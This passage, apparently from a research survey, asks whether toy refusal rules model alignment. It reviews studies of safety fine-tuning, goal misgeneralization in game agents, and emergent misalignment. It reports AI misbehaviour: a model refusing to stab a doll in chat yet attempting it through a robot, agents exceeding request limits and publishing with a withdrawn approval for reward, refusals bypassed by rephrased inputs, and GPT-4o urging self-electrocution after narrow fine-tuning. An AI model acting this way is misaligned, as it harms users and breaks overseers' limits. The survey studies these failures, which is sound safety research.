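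An experimenter can train one network on both rules by assigning refusals to pairs of operands from 0 to 35 and stars to pairs from 36 to 71. Replacing each operand a by 71 − a swaps the two sets and keeps all the sums consistent, so neither rule has an advantage. Over many seeds, networks should lose their refusals and keep their stars just as often as the reverse, so a single network that does this isn't evidence that restraint is fragile.

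Controls that differ from the refusal rule in one respect are more informative. The star could cover a smaller set of pairs, appear in fewer training examples, depend on the sum instead of the operands, or mark a random list of pairs. If a rule's survival depends on these properties, the experiment provides evidence about which rules a network learns first and which it keeps. The result would be the same if the refusal rule also used a star as its output.

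A defender of the experiment could cite Soares's argument that a common structure supports capabilities while nothing similar supports the right objectives. A refusal rule with no connection to addition might reproduce that imbalance, which is a reasonable motive for studying such rules. But the star has no connection to addition either, so it reproduces the imbalance equally well. If stars and refusals disappear together, the experiment shows that training can discard an unsupported rule while a network acquires a well-supported skill, which is a result about the order and difficulty of learning.

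## Refusal rules in synthetic tasks compared with refusal in language models

In an addition table, a refusal rule is interchangeable with a star rule, but language models also learn to refuse from examples, in which developers pair harmful requests with replies such as "I can't help with that". If a small network that learns a "refuse" token changes in the same way as a language model that learns such replies, an output rule could be a reasonable stand-in for at least this part of alignment. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence, comparing a small version of this training with real models.

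### Operators, operands and a null token

An instruction usually has an operator (what to do) and an operand (what to do it to). "Design a bomb" is unsafe. "Design a cycle" has the same operator and is safe, and so is "Provide the history of bombs", which is about the same object. A model therefore has to judge the combination. The researchers reproduced this in an artificial language:

1. **Operands.** A formal grammar, which is a set of rules for expanding symbols into other symbols, generates strings of 15 to 25 symbols.
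2. **Operators.** Each of twelve tokens stands for a one-to-one substitution of symbols. An input names two operators, and the correct output is the string after both substitutions.
3. **Ability.** A transformer with about three million parameters trains for 100,000 steps on the strings and substitutions, with no refusals.
4. **Marking.** The researchers split the grammar into two branches. With strings from one branch, eight of ten operators count as safe. With strings from the other, eight count as unsafe. (They kept two operators out of this stage for later tests.)
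5. **Fine-tuning.** The network trains for another 10,000 steps at a lower learning rate. It must still carry out safe instructions, but for unsafe ones it must output a "null" token at every position.

No string is unsafe by itself, because each kind of string has some safe operators and some unsafe ones. The sizes of the sets imply that two of the ten operators are unsafe with every string and two are safe with every string, so whether an operator is safe depends on the string for only six of them. The network still can't follow the rule by looking at one part of the input, just as it can't under combination refusal in the addition table.

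The refusals are a form of withholding, because by the end of step 3 the networks can already produce the correct output for combinations they must later refuse. Supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of the null token for these combinations, while direct preference optimization and unlearning also lower the probability of the correct substitution. With all three methods, the networks gave the null output on at least 99.6% of unsafe test inputs and scored at least 98.6% on safe ones.

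### What fine-tuning changed inside the network

The researchers first looked at activations, the numbers that a layer produces for a given input. For each input they computed

τ = distance to the average unsafe activation − distance to the average safe activation.

τ is an input's distance from the unsafe average minus its distance from the safe average, so an input at distances 5 and 2 has τ = 3, and one at distances 2 and 5 has τ = −3. After fine-tuning, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. The gap between the clusters was wider with the methods that produced more robust refusals.

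They then examined how fine-tuning changed the weights. For a layer with original weight matrix W, the update ΔW is the new matrix minus W. The update had almost no effect on safe inputs but a clear effect on unsafe ones. It added a component to the unsafe inputs that lay mostly in the null space of W's transpose, which is the set of directions the original layer could not produce. Later layers can use this component, which safe inputs lack, to trigger the null token.

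The layer's shape partly explains the null-space result. The layer turns 192 numbers into 768, so W can reach at most 192 of the 768 output dimensions. A random direction of length 1 would have a component of about √(576/768) = 0.87 in the null space. The comparison with a network that the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary instructions is more informative. That network's update lay less in the null space than the safety updates did.

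The researchers obtained causal evidence by setting the weights to W + αΔW and varying α. Between α = 0 and α = 1, behavior changed mainly on unsafe inputs. Beyond α = 1, a network trained with the supervised method refused more robustly and did no worse on safe inputs. All the networks still carried out many unsafe instructions when the researchers altered the form of the input. The alterations that got past refusal produced activations close to those of safe inputs.

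The same signs appeared partly in real models. Jain and colleagues compared Meta's Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions on short prompts such as "design cycle" and "design bomb". Safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters in both chat models. This evidence is fairly good, although the prompts were easier to separate than the artificial inputs because some unsafe examples, such as "hijack airplanes" and "poison environment", contain a verb that suggests harm. The evidence from the weights is only suggestive. It covers only Llama-2, and Meta had not released a version trained only to follow instructions, so the measured weight change reflects both learning to follow instructions and learning to refuse.

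### A thin layer over an intact ability

An earlier study with some of the same researchers, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, examines how fine-tuning affects the capabilities a model already has. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) count a model as having a capability if a simple linear formula can read the right answer from one of its layers, even when the final output is different. They call a small learned change on top of a capability a wrapper.

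In the main experiment, a small transformer learned to count letters in strings, in some runs almost always the letter a. It was then fine-tuned to count b's. Some of the fine-tuning strings had exactly one more b than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. Networks that had barely practiced counting b's before fine-tuning did well only on strings with this pattern. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to make the network count a's again. A linear probe could also still recover the number of a's from the network's activations. A higher learning rate did more damage to the ability to count a's.

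The researchers repeated the test on models that write short children's stories. These models had learned to include features such as a plot twist, and fine-tuning then discouraged twists. To find out whether the ability was gone, the researchers trained the models to write twists again, alongside a control model that had never seen any. Two of the fine-tuned models and the control all started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 300 steps, the two fine-tuned models produced twists in 69% and 81% of stories, against 44% for the control. All of these percentages match fractions of 16, so the samples may have been as small as 16 stories. But the loss showed a similar advantage for the fine-tuned models, falling within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

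If refusal works like this, a network that follows a refusal rule may be an ordinary adding network with a small detector attached. A small change in the weights would then be enough to remove the rule, so a sharp drop in how often the network follows it wouldn't be evidence of any deep reorganization.

Neither study shows how a sudden gain in capability affects a rule, because in both, the model had the ability before it learned the rule. In a grokking experiment, the network starts without the ability. It might build its detector into the addition circuit as that circuit forms, or it might keep the two separate. The fine-tuning results don't indicate which is more likely.

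### What the comparison validates

The artificial language reproduces how a trained refusal works, including the separation of inputs into clusters and the small weight update behind it, but not a reason for refusing. The marked combinations are unsafe only because the researchers call them unsafe, and training the model to output a star instead of the null token would have produced the same clusters and the same update.

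The 2024 study doesn't show whether any of the signs are specific to safety, because its baseline is a network that learned no special output rule at all. A language model trained to answer in French whenever someone asks about gardening might also develop separate clusters and a narrow weight update. Using a model fine-tuned in this way as a control would help to test whether the signs are specific to safety.

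Llama, though, was trained on text about bombs and what they do to people, so "unsafe" isn't an arbitrary label for it, and its refusals could depend on more than whether an input belongs to a marked set. One test is to change the situation and see whether the refusals carry over.

### From chat to action

Someone who refuses to explain a harmful act because they object to the harm will usually refuse to perform it too. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is true of seven leading language models, using a two-armed robot and a matching simulation. In the only openly harmful task, the user asks the robot to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which is a baby doll. The other four tasks sound ordinary. One is to put a can on a burner, but the can contains compressed air.

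The models refused 73% of the time when a user named the objects in text and asked for instructions, but only 19% of the time when the models saw camera images and controlled the simulated robot's grippers. With the same type of control on the physical robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials.

Failure to recognize the objects doesn't explain the whole drop. Refusal stayed at 18% when the robot-controlling models were given a list of the objects. On three of the tasks, models with the same list refused in 172 of 210 samples when they were told in text that they controlled a robot, but never refused when they had to issue the movements.

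The transcripts from the physical robot suggest several kinds of failure. In 174 runs, a model complied with the burner request without mentioning pressure, explosion or flammability. This looks like a failure to think through the consequences, which is at least as much a capability failure as an alignment failure. The clearest violation without such a capability failure came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused to stab the doll in every text trial, but in the simulation, with the same list of objects, it identified the doll as the target and attempted the stab every time. Sun and colleagues treat this as a failure of alignment to generalize, though they acknowledge that stabbing a doll isn't inherently violent.

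In other results, refusal looks closer to concern about a consequence than to a reaction to forbidden words. Two of Anthropic's Claude models agreed to every plain text request about the doll, yet the doll task drew more refusals than any other when the models controlled the robot arms. On the physical robot, 35 of the 69 doll refusals made before any movement were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. The numbers are rough because each task had only one wording and a language model labeled the simulated trials.

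In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in conversation and with tools for carrying them out. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the requests in conversation but only 10% when the prompt told it to use the tools. Just making the tools visible lowered refusal in all eight models, even when they were told to reply in ordinary prose.

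The researchers then found a direction in each model's activations that separated harmful from harmless requests in conversation. With tools present, the same direction still separated them fairly well, scoring from 0.76 to 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a request had to register as much more harmful along this direction before the models refused it. Information about harm was therefore available in both settings, but it led to refusal less readily with tools. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the wording and the method of scoring compliance also differed between the settings.

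Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found a similar gap in five models. Of the harmful requests that each model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. An internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when an unsafe call followed. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented some of these calls, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all and seldom by leading it to a safer call. This is what one would expect if the signal mainly affects whether the model declines and has little influence on which action it chooses.

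### When the safety data arrive

Developers usually add refusals to a model that already has most of its abilities. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced them during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens (pieces of text). The safety material included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals. They added it to three versions of the model, starting at the beginning of training, after 20% or after 60%. They trained a fourth version only on safe text throughout.

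With ordinary sampling, introducing the safety material at 20% or 60% gave the safest models. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, starting at 20% did best. When the researchers instead tagged harmful text during training and then, when sampling, discarded continuations likely to lead to the tag, introducing the safety material from the beginning worked best.

An earlier start also made it easier for a linear classifier to separate safe from harmful text inside the model, especially with the tags. So the models with the cleanest separation weren't the safest under ordinary sampling. This makes the clusters in the 2024 study weaker evidence of success, because a network can distinguish unsafe inputs clearly and still refuse them unreliably.

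Sam and colleagues hypothesize that safety material introduced too early might teach shallow shortcuts, while a model that has already formed stable concepts can connect refusal to them more deeply. Models that were given safety material later also saw less of it in total, although the results didn't simply follow the amount.

If the hypothesis is right, a rule that an addition network learns before it can add would be especially fragile. An experimenter could test this by introducing refusal labels at different points before and after the network learns to add, while keeping the total number of refusal examples the same. The study doesn't test this because it compares finished models and doesn't follow refusal through a sudden gain in ability.

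### Two readings of the evidence

An output rule is a reasonable stand-in for refusal in language models if that refusal is itself little more than an output rule. On this view, training links a certain kind of request to a certain kind of reply, and the link weakens when the output is a tool call or a robot arm movement instead. A null token in a small network is then a simplified version of refusal. The null token doesn't reflect a value held by the network, but this matters little because refusal in a language model may not reflect one either.

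On the other reading, a refusal rule in a synthetic task captures only the shallow part of refusal in language models. Language models also carry information about harm that survives when refusal fails, and they can hesitate over a request involving a doll because the doll might be a child. Narrow training can also change a language model's character broadly. A small network trained on sums has nothing comparable, since its only information about harm is which inputs are on the list to refuse.

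The evidence supports the first reading for the link between recognizing harm and refusing, and the second for the recognition itself. An experimenter could test how far the resemblance goes using the two-operation network, where refusals appear only in the addition examples. If the network fails to refuse on multiplication but the forbidden set can still be read from inside it, the failure would resemble the one Rodríguez and colleagues found. If the set can't be read either, the network is failing for a different reason.

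Even if a refusal rule in a synthetic task closely resembled refusal in a language model, studying it would not answer the main question about the sharp left turn. The rule is shallow by construction, so its disappearance during grokking could show how shallow training fails, but not whether a system that really objects to harm would also stop objecting.

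## Agents in which capability and goal can be told apart

An agent's route through a maze shows how well it navigates, and its destination shows what it was heading for. A network that fills in an addition table doesn't give separate evidence of its ability and its goal.

### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations, in video games that generate new levels automatically. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still got through the level, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

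The researchers counted it as a capability failure if an agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it reached the end but missed the coin. Goal misgeneralization became much rarer when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. Agents trained without any such levels still hit the coin more often than they would have hit an invisible one, so the coin had some effect on their behavior.

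It is harder to say what the agent was heading for instead. "Move right" and "go to the wall" both fit its behavior, so the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. The agent also had a second component, a critic, which estimates future reward and guides learning. But the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and didn't noticeably depend on whether a coin was visible, so the two components had learned different substitutes for the coin.

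In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though half the keys were useless. The agent collected keys as if they were valuable in themselves, not just for opening chests.

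The researchers also used the agent-or-device comparison of Orseau and colleagues, in a small grid where any open square could be the goal. Lower scores mean better predictions. For a policy that walked to the goal's old position, the agent descriptions scored 14.1 nats and the device descriptions 30, which gave a probability of 0.9999 that the policy was an agent. For a policy that had memorized one route and moved randomly elsewhere, the agent descriptions scored 72 and the device descriptions 69, which gave a probability of 0.07. The method can therefore distinguish a lost goal from a lost skill in this grid, though not on the addition table.

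### The same training with a different seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for color over shape. The test may be flawed, however, because the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made the line vanish about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*).

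They removed the flaw by drawing new objects and using a 5 × 5 maze without dead ends. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. In the first set, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line under conditions that differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights and training mazes.

The researchers tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes and measured capability and preference separately. Capability was the average number of steps to an object, about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Preference was the share of mazes in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

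Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. Several had no preference but navigated just as well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line while others still chose the gem. They favor the explanation that agents relied on different color channels depending on the random seed, because training did not require a particular one. A computer image stores red, green and blue separately, and yellow consists of red and green, so an agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the green channel can find a green line the same way.

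This is only part of the explanation. In a second set of 100 agents, trained on a plain black background, the preference for a green line over a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference for the gem over the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

The researchers then trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If 1 in 512 is the true rate, a study with 100 seeds would have had an 18% chance of including such an agent.

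### A target that depends on the maze

A single agent can also head for different things in different mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. Alex Turner, a member of the group, argues that researchers have to study a policy to find out whether it has goals.

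They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge at some square. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a formula that used three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. This modest improvement shows that the agent's destination wasn't random. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the researchers controlled for the number of steps to it.

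The researchers then looked for the target inside the network. The layer halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, and 11 of these channels tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the square where the routes diverge changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

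Setting one of the network's 32,768 activations at that point to a high value often sent the agent toward the corresponding part of the maze. This didn't work everywhere, and moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Still, the agent has an internal marker for its destination, and people can move that marker without retraining. That marker is closer to the represented objective that Hubinger and colleagues have in mind than anything known in the addition network, although it doesn't show that the maze network searches over possible routes.

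### Predicting the target from the training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict from an agent's training history alone what it will head for. They trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. One agent learned each of the 12 combinations of three colors and four shapes. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second target, which produced another 96 agents. Further training sequences, in which some mazes also contained an unrewarded distractor object, brought the total to 298.

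The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. The set included one color and two shapes that no agent had learned to seek. Attributing a preference to an agent requires evidence from choices among many different pairs. The researchers gave each object a score, like a chess player's rating, and used the scores to predict which object an agent would reach more often in pairs they had set aside. For the 108 agents trained without distractors, the predictions were correct in 89.7% of these pairs. Training had rewarded each agent for reaching one object at a time, so it had not required a consistent ranking.

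Shape influenced the agents' choices more than color did, and the cross had the strongest influence of all. An agent's first target still affected its choices after it learned a second one. When the two targets shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the agent learned to value the new feature less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a small model. Each feature has a weight, and an object's value v is the sum of its features' weights. An agent alone with the object reaches it with probability e^v/(1 + e^v). Training on a target raises its value to a fixed level by increasing the weights of its features. In the full model, agents can also learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another.

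In a constructed example of the simple version, all the weights start at 0 and training raises the target's value to 4. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 2 each. A black cross now has a value of 2, so training on it adds 1 to black and 1 to cross. The final weights are 2 for red, 3 for cross and 1 for black. Training on the black cross alone would have given black and cross a weight of 2 each, so the earlier training strengthened cross and halved what the agent learned about black. Because red has a weight of 2 and black a weight of 1, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to go to a red ring as to a black one, even though its most recent target was black.

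The full model predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages even when fitted only to agents trained in one stage. A version that considered only the last target did much worse. A version that ignored the order of the targets did almost as well as the full model, so the order had a fairly small effect overall.

A weakness is that Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that the many similar training sequences partly make up for this, which is reasonable for the general patterns but not for an individual agent. Shape mattered more than color in their mazes, whereas color seemed to matter more in those of Langosco and colleagues. Neither is a general default, so an experimenter would have to find out which features a particular kind of network learns most easily.

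### From the corner to the cheese

To test what happens to a goal during a sudden improvement, researchers have to follow the target during training. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, using a mouse in an empty room of 11 × 11 squares. The mouse starts at a random square and moves one square at a time. Reaching the cheese earns 1 point, which shrinks by 2% for each extra step. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

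The researchers measured performance by regret, which is the best average reward any policy could earn minus the average reward the agent's policy earns. If the cheese is 10 steps away, the best possible reward is 0.98⁹ = 0.83. A mouse that takes 20 steps to get there earns 0.98¹⁹ = 0.68, so its regret for that episode is 0.15. The mouse and the cheese have only 14,520 possible arrangements, so the researchers could calculate the average regret exactly.

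It fell in steps. The agent kept one policy for a long time and then switched quite quickly to another:

- **Up and left.** The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
- **To the corner, past the cheese.** The mouse heads for the top-left corner and goes through the cheese if it is on the way.
- **To the cheese.** The mouse takes a shortest path to the cheese.

At some settings, agents skipped the middle policy. Where it did appear, the time of the first switch was very predictable. If α is the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese and γ is the discount factor (0.98 in the main runs), the switch came after roughly

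−180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

training steps, or about 990 in the main runs. The error was at most about 9%, although the runs had different seeds. Grokking times in Xu's experiments varied far more between seeds.

### When a more complex policy wins

Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They measure complexity by the local learning coefficient (LLC, or λ), which describes how precisely the weights must be set for a policy to keep working.

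Around a given solution, the weight settings whose regret is at most ε higher form a region. As ε gets smaller, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. In a constructed example with two weights, x and y, the regret is x². The value of y makes no difference, so the region is a strip with a width proportional to √ε, and λ = 1/2. If the regret is instead x² + y², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. λ is therefore low for a policy that works with many different weight settings, and rises as more weights need to be just right.

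For a network with many weights, the researchers estimated λ by randomly disturbing the weights around a checkpoint, in a way that favors low regret, and measuring how much the regret rose. Their estimate is 1,000 times the average rise. Over 25 runs, it averaged 28 for the first policy, 126 for the second and 329 for the third, in which the mouse goes straight to the cheese. Disturbing the weights therefore raised regret by an average of about 0.03 under the first policy and 0.33 under the third.

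The theory describes an idealized learner that considers all possible weight settings at once and updates their probabilities after every episode. After n episodes, the learner's score for a solution with regret G is approximately

nG + λ ln n,

and it prefers the solution with the lower score. Suppose a complex policy has a regret that is lower by δG and an LLC that is higher by δλ than those of a simple policy. The complex policy wins when n·δG is greater than δλ·ln n. The changeover therefore comes at the number of episodes n* for which

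n*/ln n* = δλ/δG.

As a constructed example, suppose the cheese is in the corner in 98% of episodes, and a mouse that always goes to the corner loses an average of 0.5 points in each of the others. Then δG = 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. If δλ = 10, the right-hand side is 1,000, and n* is about 9,100, because ln 9,100 is about 9.1. The learner's preference changes quickly around this point. With smaller terms left out, it favors the simple policy by about 100 to 1 after 8,600 episodes and the complex policy by about 74 to 1 after 9,600.

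If the cheese is always in the corner, δG is zero and no amount of training will favor the complex policy. This suggests an explanation for the CoinRun result. Moving 2% of the coins makes δG small but not zero, so enough training can favor the more complex policy.

The experiment confirmed that the LLC rises sharply when the regret drops. It didn't test the formula for n*, because the exact relation between the idealized learner and ordinary gradient training is still unknown. The theory also assumes that no episode can earn more than the best average reward from its starting position, which excludes many environments where chance affects the reward.

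Lack of exploration may be a simpler reason why the early policies last so long. A mouse that hardly ever moves right or down has few chances to learn that it can reach cheese that way. The later policies would be more complex in that case too.

The mouse experiment also separates skill from aim less clearly than CoinRun does, because moving up and left in an empty room takes almost no skill, while getting to the end of a CoinRun level does take skill. The middle policy uses the position of the cheese, since the mouse stays in line with cheese directly above it or to its left. But when the cheese is to the right, it isn't clear whether the mouse can't find it or is heading for something else.

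Each switch brought the mouse closer to what the reward was meant to teach, so the transitions improved its alignment, the opposite of a sharp left turn. Elliott and colleagues instead warn that if a training run ends before n*, a simpler, misaligned policy may still be preferred.

The transitions also differ from grokking as Nanda and colleagues describe it, in which a general method replaces a memorized list that needs larger weights. Each new policy of the mouse had a higher LLC than the one before. The two results don't contradict each other, because weight size and the LLC are different measures. After the last switch, the LLC slowly fell while the mouse's behavior stayed almost the same, so the network was still simplifying after it had learned the task.

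### Permissions in language-model agents

The mazes have targets but no restraints. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied restraints in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model that carried out tasks with software tools. In one group of tasks, the model had to complete jobs using local computation and requests to an outside service. The instructions limited how many requests it could make, but the tools allowed more. Extra requests produced more real work and so earned more reward. Shen kept only tasks that the model could complete within the rules and in which some violation would earn more than any permitted strategy.

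One copy of the model trained on the reward for work alone. Another lost one point if it broke a rule at any time during the task. Shen then tested both copies and the original model on the same jobs under a strict limit and a looser one, with 48 attempts under each limit.

| | Original model | Trained on reward alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a violation, strict limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
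| Work done, strict limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, looser limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on reward alone made the model better at the work and much more likely to break the limit. The gain in skill was real, because the model also did more work when a looser limit allowed it. The penalty didn't simply make the model do less work in every case. In one pair of tasks, it used 9 requests under the strict limit and 17 under the looser one, where it completed all the work.

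Even when only 25% of the training tasks let the model gain reward through a violation, continued training on reward alone led it to commit violations in 97.9% of attempts on new tasks with a strict limit. Shen also recorded violations on tasks where the original model had committed none.

To find out whether respect for permissions transfers, Shen tested the models on a different kind of task, in which they had to prepare a product for release with up-to-date evidence and approval while the owner changed the requirements partway through. In one example, the owner replaced a validation rule and withdrew an approval after the work was finished. The model trained on reward alone published with the old approval, while the one trained with the penalty first obtained a new report and a new approval. Both models did all the work on 32 new tasks of this kind, but the model trained on reward alone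 finished without a violation in 53.1% of attempts, compared with 89.1% for the penalized model.

Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Shen trained two models, one of them with a penalty, only on repairing software and reporting the results. Both were then given a limited resource to allocate. The penalty reduced profitable violations from 45.2% to 27.4% of attempts. With wider permission, the penalized model did more work than the other (0.646 against 0.572).

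This is good evidence that the penalty affects the model's behavior beyond the training tasks, but what the model learned is less clear. A habit of rechecking the instructions before the last step would explain the results on the release tasks, even if the model had no general respect for permissions. Reward training may also have made the comparison model worse, which would account for part of the gap between 53.1% and 89.1%. Shen compared one trained model per condition, so the results don't show how much the outcome depends on the seed.

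### What an addition table could have predicted

Some of these findings have close counterparts among the constructed output rules, while others depend on features that an addition table lacks.

| Finding in agents | Nearest counterpart in the addition table | What the table lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A few distinguishing cases decide between two targets that fit the rest of training | Two refusal rules that agree on nearly all the training pairs | Nothing essential |
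| The seed alone can change the target | The same two rules with many seeds | Nothing essential |
| Complex policies replace simple ones in sudden stages | A network that adds everywhere and later learns the refusals | Exploration |
| An old target affects what the agent learns about a new one | Two refusal rules with shared symbols, taught one after the other | Nothing essential |
| One ranking predicts choices among many pairs of objects | Overlapping sets of accepted answers | Targets that exist apart from the answer |
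| Skill survives when the target moves | None | A target that can move separately from the skill |
| Changing one activation redirects a whole route | Changing a detector so that one answer becomes a refusal | Many steps toward one target |
| Agents collect keys they don't need | None | Consequences |
| Agents discover violations that earn more reward | None, because "refuse" is always the best answer on forbidden pairs | Consequences and exploration |
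| Respect for permissions transfers to new tasks | Refusal that carries over from addition to multiplication | Rules with a meaning the learner already knows |

The addition table is a good stand-in for ambiguity because, in the two-group version of combination refusal, two rules already fit the training data equally well. An experimenter could add a few of the left-out pairs from within a group to the training data, as Langosco and colleagues moved a few coins, or train hundreds of networks with different seeds. These experiments would probably show the same sensitivity to rare examples and to chance, using much less compute.

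The formula for n* also applies to the table, since the theory began with supervised learning. Loss takes the place of regret, and a rule that covers few pairs has a small δG, so the network should need more data before the rule is worth learning. But n is the number of independent examples, and a grokking run reuses the same few thousand pairs, so the formula can't directly give the training step at which the transition will happen.

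An experimenter could test for only some of Brown and Young's results on the table. Training on one set of forbidden symbols could be tested to see whether it makes a second set harder to learn, and something like the constructed color-and-shape example might well happen there. But even with overlapping sets of accepted answers, the table can't show that a preferred object stays preferred when it is farther away or behind a wall, because the table's answers have no location and take no effort to reach.

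Mini and colleagues could move a marker and watch the agent choose a sensible route to a new place. The same kind of change to an addition network might make it output a refusal instead of a sum, but one changed answer can't show whether the network would adjust its later steps to reach a different goal.

An agent's behavior determines what it learns from. A network trained on the table is given the right answer for every training pair, including the forbidden ones, whatever it currently outputs. By contrast, Shen's model had to try an extra request before the reward could reinforce it, and a mouse that never goes right receives no reward for doing so. A more capable agent may therefore find violations that a weaker one never tries, and a test on the weaker agent would miss them.

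A model that learns to add also becomes able to break the rule competently, but the training labels never reward it for doing so. Shen's model could get more work done by exceeding its limit, so the reward that improved its work also trained it to break the rule. Shen's case is much closer to Soares's concern that skill at pursuing an objective works against restraints.

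## Number rules that change how a language model behaves elsewhere

Shen started with a language model that had already learned from a great deal of text about rules, approvals and limits, whereas an addition network starts with random weights. This difference matters most when a language model's training data are almost as bare as the addition table. In two lines of research, training language models on lists of numbers changed how they behaved on other subjects.

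### Numbers with a bad reputation

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a language model misbehave on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues discovered it in OpenAI's GPT-4o after fine-tuning the model only on insecure code. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount that the model then told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity.

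Another dataset from Betley and colleagues used lists of numbers instead of code. In about 15,000 examples, the model had to continue a list, and the training answers used numbers with negative associations, such as 666, which many people link to the devil. Using such numbers is an output rule much like those for the addition table.

Domingues and colleagues list this dataset among those that cause wider misbehavior only when the prompt contains a trigger. The prompt has to introduce a list of three to eight numbers with a stock phrase such as "Looking at these numbers:", ask for more numbers and specify the format of the answer. Someone who asked the model only ordinary questions might conclude that the training had changed nothing else. Models trained on insecure code misbehave more widely without such a trigger.

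Domingues and colleagues didn't train on the number lists themselves, but they fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 other datasets. They tested for eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception and discrimination, and left out test prompts on the subject of the training data. If a model misbehaves at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r).

A rise from 60% to 76%, for example, gives 0.16/0.40 = 0.4. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, and fine-tuning may have had little effect on Qwen because it changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one seed.

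One of the 13 datasets, the closest to arithmetic, consisted of misaligned answers to mathematics problems. Models trained on it gave misaligned answers about 0% of the time on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used, but their deception shift was 0.31. Training on good answers to the same kinds of prompts generally produced almost no shift, so practice at mathematics probably didn't cause it. However, the deception test pressures a model to deny a fact, and a model trained on bad answers may just have learned to give false ones. That habit would extend beyond arithmetic, but it wouldn't clearly be a new goal.

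### Why some prompts are affected more than others

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that they could predict, before any fine-tuning, which prompts would bring out misbehavior. They compared the original model's activations for each test prompt with its average activations for the training prompts, using 1 minus the cosine similarity as a distance. After fine-tuning on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, the prompts closest to the training data drew the worst answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models.

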